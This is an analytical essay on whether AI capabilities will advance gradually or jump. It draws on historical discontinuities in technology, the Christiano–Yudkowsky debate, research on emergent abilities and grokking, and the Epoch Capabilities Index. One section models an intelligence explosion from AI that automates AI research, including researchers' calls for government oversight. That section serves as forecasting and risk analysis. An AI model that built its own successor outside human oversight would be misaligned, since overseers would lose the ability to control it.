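This is a strong argument that the effects of AI will be gradual but a weak argument that its invention will be, for the same reason as Brooks's remarks about old factory equipment. It also creates a difficulty for Christiano, whose argument requires customers to adopt the weaker systems quickly enough to change the economy before stronger ones exist. Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption is slow, but draws the opposite conclusion. He suggests that a company could have the technology for a true self-driving car, and for something far more powerful, years before regulators let it sell the car. Economic output would then stay close to its old trend while laboratories advanced rapidly.

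So a gradualist cannot simply combine these arguments. If adoption is fast, the economy is a good indicator of what AI can do, but large effects arrive soon after the technology. If adoption is slow, people have longer to adjust to each product, but someone who watches only the economy will get little warning of what laboratories have developed.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts spent several years investigating whether technologies usually advance by small steps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected around ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, some by offering a reward. They then looked for measures with usable historical data. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, one such measure was the weight of cotton a worker could clean in a day.

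They measured the size of a jump in years of earlier progress:

jump in years = (new value − value expected from the earlier trend) ÷ earlier yearly rate

If a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year, it would reach 610 after five years on that trend. An invention that then raises it to 800 puts it 190 units above the trend, a jump equal to 95 years of progress at the previous rate (190 ÷ 2). For a trend that grows by a percentage each year, the researchers calculated how long growth at that percentage would have taken to get from the trend value to the new record.

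Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are very cold, are a good real example of a jump in progress. Physicists have long looked for ones that work at higher temperatures. The first, mercury, was discovered in 1911 and works below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was about 35 kelvin, an average rise of 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 35.4 kelvin in 1987. That year, physicists found a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen that worked at about 93 kelvin. This was 57.6 kelvin above the trend, equal to about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

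A slightly worse version came first, as Christiano would expect. A related compound set the 1986 record, which was itself 26 years ahead of the trend. That record also surprised physicists, who thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. So experts believed there was no path before the precursor appeared, and the much larger step followed a year later.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the researchers last updated substantially in 2020, gives results for 38 trends. Twenty of them contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained at least one of more than a hundred. Many of these jumps were departures from trends so sparse or irregular that nobody could have extrapolated them with confidence. Grace therefore judged which ones clearly broke an established trend, and was left with ten events that produced clear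 jumps of more than a century:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
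| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Yttrium superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the most famous of these. Grace (2015) writes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful.

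### What the record implies for a new technology

Clear jumps of more than a century's progress occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, a given trend has about a 3% chance of one in the next thirty years. The true figure for ordinary trends is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Although such jumps were rare, they accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends studied.

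Jumps can be rare in any one trend without being rare across a whole field. Someone who followed twenty independent measures for thirty years would have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one jump of this size. Measures of AI are not independent, since one new method can improve several at once, but the calculation shows why finding a jump in some measure is much easier than predicting which measure will jump.

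Large jumps were also more common in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind had an average of 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The six trends that came close to measuring how well a product did its main job had two such jumps between them, and none of more than a century. The samples are small, but the pattern fits Christiano's argument that people work hardest on what they most want and so leave less room for large jumps there. The Paris Gun is an example of a large jump in something people wanted less. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the earlier record in the data was about 1 mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small charge. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

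If customers and developers care mainly about how much useful work an AI can do, that amount should grow more smoothly than most trends. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress.

This evidence applies less well to a technology that has no earlier trend. The method needs at least two earlier values to establish a rate, so the first aeroplane flight cannot count as a jump in the speed of aeroplanes. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats the first appearance of a new kind of thing as a separate case, which must happen once for every measure that starts at zero. People who think that general AI is a better version of present systems can apply the low rate to it directly. Those who hold premise 2 in its strong form, and think that present systems lack the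 essential ingredient, are predicting a new kind of thing, so the low rate gives them less reason to expect a gradual approach.

A jump can also be the start of a faster trend. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. After 1987 the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times as fast as before. Grace offers this only as a quick observation, but it suggests that people should not count on a long pause after a jump.

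### How the choice of measure and trend changes the count

The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time. The first figure is so large because it comes from dividing by the all-time record's yearly growth rate, which was tiny because nobody had built anything taller than the greatest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

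The size of a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The Great Eastern seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it about 400 years ahead if ship size had been growing by a steady percentage. But warships of the period had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The curve had to fail eventually, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

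Sometimes a jump exists only for certain uses of an invention. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took more than a week. Ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Even the atomic bomb did not at first clearly improve explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* roughly estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars and excluding development, while a ton of TNT itself cost about $10,400. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* counts this as some support for the idea that progress is smoothest on the measures people care about most. But by 1950, according to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than conventional firebombing. And in August 1945,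 the cost per ton mattered little to Japan, where a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

### Smooth in hindsight

Yudkowsky thinks this freedom to choose the measure makes gradualism nearly empty. Whatever happens, he says, someone will be able to look back and find earlier systems that led up to the final one, or a line on a graph that never jumped. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a test, but when it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. People later work out how to measure its IQ and see that it was improving at the same rate all along.

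The dispute became more specific over perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. A commenter on Alexander's blog noted that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on this measure. In reply, Yudkowsky called this "a shell game", in which a model's abilities jump, someone points to a different quantity that stayed smooth, and the audience is then supposed to expect smooth progress in abilities. He said someone could use the smooth trend to predict the jumps only if they had already watched AI develop on a few other planets and knew which abilities appeared at which level of perplexity. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website of a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, repeats the objection with chess, arguing that nobody can say in advance what level of perplexity goes with what strength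 of play.

Christiano called the objection "totally bogus". He was willing to predict gradual progress in things that people plainly care about, such as the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and its scores on existing tests. He thought Yudkowsky should propose other measures if these were the wrong ones. Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky kept describing gradualists as people surprised by events, while making few predictions of his own that could fail. Yudkowsky's forecast for the period before the end looks much like Christiano's, with steady growth in most things.

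Naming the measure in advance answers the charge of hindsight, and it meant Christiano could be proved wrong. In 2021 he guessed that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, would quickly reach sales of less than $10 million a year, which would then double annually. That implies less than $160 million by late 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic said that its own coding tool was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Christiano had badly underestimated how fast the market for such tools would grow. But fast growth is not necessarily a jump, and his mistake mainly shows that someone can be right to expect small steps and wrong about how soon they will come.

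Yudkowsky's objection still applies to anyone who uses a smooth trend to predict when general AI will arrive. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was more than three centuries ahead of the trend in ship speeds, but aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years, and an engineer who followed their range could have predicted it. Grace similarly argues that people could plausibly have predicted the first intercontinental missile from the progress of rockets. In both cases engineers knew how wide the ocean was, but nobody knows what level of perplexity, sales or test scores a system must reach to be general AI, so even a perfectly smooth trend would not show how much further there is to go.

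## What could make AI capability jump?

Smooth progress in AI capability so far doesn't rule out a sudden jump later, but anyone who expects one should be able to say what would cause it. Some proposed causes involve an idea that nobody has had yet, while others could work with LLMs as they are.

### A missing component

General intelligence might depend on parts that do very little until all of them are present, just as a car missing only its fuel pump does not run.

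Ben Goertzel has spent much of his career on OpenCog, a project to build general AI by combining several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagine a general AI that needs ten components. With eight it would be badly impaired, and with six or seven it might do hardly anything. They call this dependence cognitive synergy.

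They then add a stronger assumption, which they call "tricky cognitive synergy", that on any single task a simple specialised program will beat the unfinished general system. This might hold because a component that has to cooperate with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. Suppose a team has finished six of the ten components and enters the result in a reading test. A rival program built only for reading tests wins. Specialised programs also win at video games and at making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the team seems to be making no progress until it adds the last few components.

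If this is right, you can't tell much from poor results about how close a project is to success, because a nearly finished project and one that will never work could have the same scores. Goertzel and Wigmore advise developers not to worry too much about producing impressive intermediate results. This advice suits people who have to explain modest results to funders, but Goertzel and Wigmore deny wanting to avoid having their own progress measured. They say they would welcome a good test of partial progress, and they don't claim to have proved anything.

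A gradualist can reply that natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful at the time, or at least does little harm. Our ancestors' brains must have worked at every stage, so general intelligence can't consist of parts that are all useless until the last one appears. This shows that a gradual route exists, but researchers may take a different one. Steam engines developed from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the final piece was in place.

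LLMs are a more serious problem for the "tricky" assumption. It implies that an unfinished general system should lose to specialised programs at almost everything, yet LLMs have displaced such programs in translation, summarising and much else. If LLMs lack only one component, such as continual learning, adding it could cause a large jump because the other components are already in place. The gradualist would expect the first version of that component to be poor. For example, it might let a model remember a few corrections for a week, long before improved versions let a model benefit from a year in the job.

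### Long tasks

Gradual improvement at each step of a task can produce a sharp improvement at the whole task. Suppose an AI does a small firm's accounts, which takes 100 steps, and any wrong step spoils the result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish the accounts correctly 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). At 99.9% per step, it will succeed 90% of the time.

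| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be less than one percentage point, and few people would notice it. But a firm that needs its accounts to be right nine times out of ten could not use the weaker AI, while it could hand the whole job to the stronger one.

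The calculation assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent. People often notice and correct their mistakes. If an AI learned to catch nine in ten of its own errors, its error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and its success at the accounts would rise from 37% to 90%, even if it did each step no better than before. A single new habit could therefore have a large effect. Errors also tend to cluster. An AI that misunderstands a tax rule will get every step that uses the rule wrong, so its success depends more on whether it knows the rule than on the number of steps.

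Gradualists reply that tasks come in all lengths. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time already finishes ten-step tasks about 90% of the time, so people will buy it for those. They can also divide the accounts into ten parts and check each part before the AI starts the next. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the AI do tasks about ten times longer, so its abilities advance steadily if errors fall steadily. A sharp threshold remains only for work that people can't divide or that takes as long to check as to do.

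Even for the undivided accounts, the change may not happen suddenly. If the error rate starts at 4% and halves every year, the success rate rises from 2% to 13%, 37%, 61% and 78% over the next four years. That is fast, but anyone testing the AI on accounts would see it happening. For a jump, errors would have to fall much faster than before, for example because a new model could check its own work well when its predecessors could not.

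### A new paradigm on computers that already exist

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued that general AI will probably arrive suddenly because LLMs are the wrong kind of system. He doesn't expect more data, reinforcement learning or anything else to turn them into general AI. He thinks general AI will come from a learning algorithm similar to the brain's, which nobody has worked out yet, and guesses it will arrive in 5 to 25 years. So he accepts premise 2 for LLMs but rejects premise 4.

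Byrnes's evidence for such an algorithm is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million units with much the same structure, which start with almost no knowledge and learn from experience. The instructions for building it have to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core. A person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without engineers having to run a research project to prepare that person's brain for it.

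Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run one at human level, and that training it would take less than a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading LLM of 2022. Companies have already built far more computing power than that for LLMs. If he is right, whoever found the algorithm would not have to wait for new data centres, which might otherwise slow progress.

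Byrnes also expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. LLMs acquire human abilities early in their development because they imitate human text. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Making such a program as good as a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it better than any human then took very little more. Few people would pay attention to the new system until it could do something that LLMs can't. From that point, he thinks, superhuman AI might be between zero and 30 person-years of research away, and no more than about two calendar years. A single training run might even get it there. Developers could then enlarge the system, speed it up and copy it.

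His argument shows how premise 2 can undermine premise 5. If LLMs don't lead to general AI, people who watch LLMs carefully are watching the wrong thing, and steady progress in LLMs doesn't help them predict when somebody will find the right algorithm.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise very large profits. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and an unusually shaped baseball bat. Few people had been working hard on any of these beforehand. He also mentions the nuclear chain reaction, which is a better comparison because physicists were missing some basic knowledge, as he thinks AI researchers are now.

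Critics reply that an inefficient version of the algorithm would come first. If the finished version needs one graphics card, a version a thousand times less efficient needs roughly a thousand, and AI companies have far more than that. One critic therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman AI on a gaming card, some company will use a large data centre to train an AI that automates much of AI research. Developers could also combine early versions with LLMs, improving existing products before the new method replaced them.

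Byrnes doubts that combining them would help. He argues that a person who automatically repeated what others said in similar situations would understand less, because she would stop noticing when something made no sense to her. He also challenges gradualists to name an obstacle that would let a system do impressive work but keep it below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. The critic answers that the obstacle is efficiency, since going from a thousand times less efficient than the brain to equally efficient would take many separate improvements.

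That seems a reasonable answer, since a simple idea can take years to develop. According to the same critic, a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but researchers needed many years to get LLMs to their present level. The history of Go doesn't clearly support Byrnes either. One version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, went from strong human play to better than any human between the 15th and the 40th hour of its training, but earlier Go programs had spent years within the human range. If LLMs correspond to those earlier programs, they will do a large share of human work before anything replaces them. Byrnes would then be wrong to expect the new paradigm to arrive in a world much like today's.

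Byrnes's estimate of the hardware is also uncertain. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells. At one byte each, they would fill about 100,000 gigabytes, and a gaming graphics card holds a few dozen. His figure can be right only if a machine could work without most of those connections or store them much more compactly.

LLMs have meanwhile done better than Byrnes predicted. He expected them to remain useful tools for researchers, in the same class as a search engine. He also gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant solution nobody had thought of, despite a million-dollar prize. The proof that Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 came partly from an LLM. If mathematicians confirm it, it will be evidence against Byrnes's low opinion of what LLMs can discover, though not directly against his view that they can't become general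 AI.

### Human evolution

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor roughly six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. But people have been to the Moon, and Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in his exchange with Paul Christiano that chimpanzees haven't built spaceships that get a tenth of the way.

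Yudkowsky reasons that natural selection could have added only a modest number of genes in that time, so a small change in design must have improved many abilities at once. Selection favoured people who were good at chipping stone axes and outwitting their neighbours, yet the same kind of brain can also design nuclear power stations. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of its effect on the world. AI developers might likewise make a small change to a system and find that it has become much better at nearly everything.

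Christiano replies that evolution selected for leaving more offspring, not for skill with technology, and chimpanzees reproduce well in their own surroundings. Humans' skill with technology was a by-product, and by-products can change abruptly because nothing has been steadily improving them. AI developers, however, want useful machines, so they will look for and sell even slight improvements in usefulness. AI Impacts' record of past technologies fits this argument, since large jumps were more common in features that were not a product's main purpose.

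Yudkowsky objects that Christiano has explained why AI might differ from evolution, but hasn't shown that AI will improve smoothly. The human case suggests that some small design changes have very wide effects, and such changes exist regardless of what the searcher is trying to achieve. Developers who are looking for them may find one sooner than evolution did, but could still get most of its benefit at once. So Christiano's reply makes evolution much weaker evidence for a jump, but doesn't make it evidence against one.

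The timing complicates the human case for both of them. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and nearly everything that separates a hunter from an astronaut is knowledge people accumulated afterwards. Much of the jump therefore came from culture and took thousands of generations. LLMs already learn from the written part of that culture, so they have had some of this benefit. But an AI that acquired an ability LLMs lack would not need thousands of generations to use it, because the knowledge is already in books.

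### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use AI to improve AI, which could accelerate progress without any new paradigm. Better AI helps researchers find improvements, but they get harder to find as the easiest ones are made. Progress speeds up by itself only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

The condition is easiest to see with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much research as the one before. Suppose also that each doubling leads to better AI, which adds to the research that a company can do. There are three cases:

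- If research effort rises by half, the next doubling takes a third longer (2 ÷ 1.5), and progress slows down.
- If effort doubles, the next doubling takes the same time.
- If effort triples, the next doubling takes two thirds as long (2 ÷ 3), the one after that takes two thirds of that, and so on.

In the last case, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next take 8 months, 5.3 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. Economists call this an intelligence explosion. No real process goes on for ever, but a few years of this growth could be dramatic.

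Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research effort. It is estimated at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both been growing roughly threefold a year. AI ability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The effect of better algorithms on this score is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from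 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured the actual figure well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under half, but effort would have to double for the feedback loops to sustain an acceleration by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to do so. Progress has stayed fast because companies have also kept adding staff and chips.

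But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points are probably worth more than the earlier ones. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers, Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

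In September 2026, a group of 22 researchers called for government action, warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). The group included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic reported that its systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development in August, with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1% in March (InfoCom, 2026, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*).

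The rise is remarkable, but AI doing 26% of the work would speed up research only modestly. If AI did that share instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), because the work AI has not taken over soon becomes the limit. This fits with Anthropic's report that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The speed-up may be larger than 1.35 if AI also helps people do the other 74% faster. It also grows quickly as AI's share rises, and at 90% the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up.

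The 22 researchers were mainly concerned with full automation. 董 gives the fullest account of their calculation in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, explaining that companies can copy an AI researcher as often as their computers allow. One leading company, which now has thousands of human researchers, could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The paper cites estimates of the return to research from three areas of AI, which mostly fall between 1.2 and 1.9. If automation were complete and returns stayed at that level, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

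The disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues is partly about how much AI adds to research effort now and partly about the return on that effort. At a return of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency needs 78% more research effort than the one before, well above the increase that AI seems to provide now. At 1.9, it needs only 44% more, and the figures from Anthropic's staff imply an increase of about 48%, which would put progress just past the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The evidence therefore leans against such an acceleration today, but the return is poorly measured, and a plausible change in it would reverse that conclusion.

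InfoCom says that the 22 researchers accept that an explosion is uncertain. Limits on hardware, research that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could each slow or prevent it. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting. There is also evidence that many improvements to algorithms bring their full benefit only in larger training runs, so better algorithms alone might not be enough to cause an explosion. Some parts of research may also take longer to automate than others. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do all the engineering for a paper but were poor at judging which ideas deserved more work.

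Such limits could turn an explosion into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation that process needs, training would still use half as much as before, so efficiency would only double. After that rapid gain, progress would return to the speed at which people could improve the other process.

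They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might get much better at writing code, proving theorems and tuning algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, without a similar gain in work such as running a hospital. The loop needs only the narrow abilities. AI research could therefore accelerate sharply for a while and still leave general AI some way off, unless the faster research produced, for example, a way for models to learn on the job. But a company with better AI also earns more money and can buy more chips, which loosens some of the limits. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that this economic loop and the technical one reinforce each other.

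Forecasters disagree about how soon AI research will be automated. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives a more than 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028, though he says he came to this view reluctantly. In August 2025, superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) gave an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Both groups were predicting a smaller change than Clark's, and they did so before most of the evidence from 2026.

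Reaching the threshold would not necessarily cause a jump. Algorithmic efficiency now doubles about every seven and a half months. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, ten more doublings would take about five years, and the change would be hard to see at first. If each took half as long, ten would take about 15 months, and most would happen in the last few weeks. A gradualist can accept the whole theory of feedback and still expect something like the slower case, in which companies automate research piece by piece and people can watch the automated share rise.

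## Have AI capabilities jumped so far?

Researchers have kept records of AI progress for years, so people can check them for jumps. Some researchers train many networks of different sizes, or test one network repeatedly during its training. Others test each leading model as it comes out. Both kinds of record contain sudden rises in scores, but the way a test is marked can make a score rise suddenly even if the ability behind it grew slowly.

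### Abilities that appear only in larger models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks that larger language models could do and smaller ones apparently could not do at all. They called these abilities emergent, and said that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their tests was adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero through several tenfold increases in training computation, then did clearly better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models didn't improve in this way until they had 68 billion, about five times as many, so the GPT-3 results would not have predicted the size at which LaMDA improved.

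People also use "emergence" more loosely. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes sharp improvements from abilities that nobody specifically trained the model to have, and from internal models of the world. An LLM may translate Persian even though nobody set out to teach it, but if translations got a little better with each new model, there was no jump. Only the sharp improvements are evidence against premise 4, which says that slightly weaker systems come before each stronger one.

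### How a scoring rule can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo attributed apparent jumps in ability to how tests are scored. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%. When they counted how many characters were wrong instead, GPT-3's progress in arithmetic looked smooth.

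More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave no credit for a nearly correct answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. By choosing an equally strict rule, Schaeffer and his colleagues also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

Testing too few models makes the effect worse. As *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains, a steep but continuous curve looks like a step if researchers measure only a few points on it, and developers often train just three or four sizes of a model.

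Strict scoring is often right, though. A bank can't use a program that gets four digits of a payment right and the fifth wrong. Useful abilities may therefore still arrive suddenly, even though Schaeffer's result shows that a smoother quantity underlies some of the jumps. People who knew to track that quantity might have seen those jumps coming.

Smooth measures can mislead too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives an example using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. In the example, two models take a test with four options per question. One always gives the first option a 100% chance. It scores 0 on the quarter of questions where that option is right and 2 on the rest, so its average is 1.5. The other gives every option a 25% chance and always scores 0.75. The second model's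 score is half the first's, yet neither model does better than chance at picking the right answer. A model's Brier score may therefore improve smoothly before the model has any ability at all.

The same paper compares models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly they predict text and is closely related to perplexity. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a tipping point, which still appeared when the researchers used continuous measures of performance. The paper therefore redefines an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). Under this definition, a small model trained for a long time can reach the same tipping point as a large model trained briefly. But researchers still can't find a tipping point until some model crosses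 it, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about perplexity.

### Hidden progress before a sudden change

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described an even more sudden change. They trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which numbers return to zero after reaching a limit, and held back part of each arithmetic table as a test. In one experiment, the network got nearly all its training examples right within a thousand steps but was almost useless on the examples it had not seen. It took close to a million steps to get those right too. They called this late, sudden generalisation grokking.

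In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a similar network, which had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, to find out what had happened before the change. The finished network represented each number as a set of angles and added two numbers by combining their angles. Knowing this, the researchers could measure how much of the method was already present at earlier stages of training. For example, they removed everything except this method from the network and checked how well it could still add.

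For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples. Over roughly the next 8,000, it gradually built up the general method, but its results on unseen sums stayed poor. Those results improved abruptly only in the last stage, as the network got rid of what it had memorised.

This is good evidence that a jump in a score can hide gradual progress, but it doesn't show that anyone would notice the progress in time. Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure because they had already worked out the finished network's method, and nobody has a finished general AI to analyse. Grokking is also easiest to produce in small networks trained on the same few examples thousands of times, whereas LLMs are trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

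### Luck and prediction

Every training run starts from random numbers, which can determine whether a model acquires an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed at it entirely, depending on the random start. Larger models were more likely to succeed, but size did not guarantee success. The paper's own experiments used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each. Abilities appeared abruptly during training, when a network learned which earlier words to consult for the task.

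The same process can therefore look gradual or sudden. Suppose that 20% of runs learn a task at one model size, 50% at the next and 80% at the one after. A researcher who averages a hundred runs at each size will see steady improvement. A company that can afford only one run at each size might see two failures followed by a complete success. Luck could also explain some of the thresholds in earlier studies that trained one model per size. Leading LLMs are probably thousands of times larger than the models in these experiments, and nobody outside the companies that train them knows how much luck affects them.

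Attempts to predict abilities before they appear have had limited success. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier than it otherwise would. From the size of this shift, they could sometimes predict whether the ability would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computation. Companies have been increasing the computation for their largest models roughly fourfold every year, so the method might give about a year's warning, but only for abilities that somebody has thought to test.

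In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing data on how scores on particular tasks change as pre-training improves. The simple straight-line relationship that forecasters hope for fitted well in only 39% of cases. Developers can predict quite accurately how well their next model will predict text, but this is often a poor guide to what it will be able to do.

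### An index built from many tests

Nobody can retrain a leading model such as GPT-6 Astra a hundred times to see how much of its ability was luck, so people have to rely on test scores. No single test is useful for long. A test hard enough for the best models of 2026 would have given every model of 2020 a score of zero.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by linking tests. Some models have taken both an old, easy test and a newer, hard one, and their results show how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty:

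score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *s* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and values of *s* that best fit all the known scores together, so the models don't all have to have taken the same tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

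The best score rose by about 6 points a year from March 2023 until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. Since then it has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The faster trend began with a small jump. On the earlier trend, the best score in mid-September 2024 would have been about 132.6. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, which was 4 points higher, or eight months of progress at the earlier rate. The full o1 model, released in December, scored 8.4 points above the earlier trend, or almost a year and a half ahead of it.

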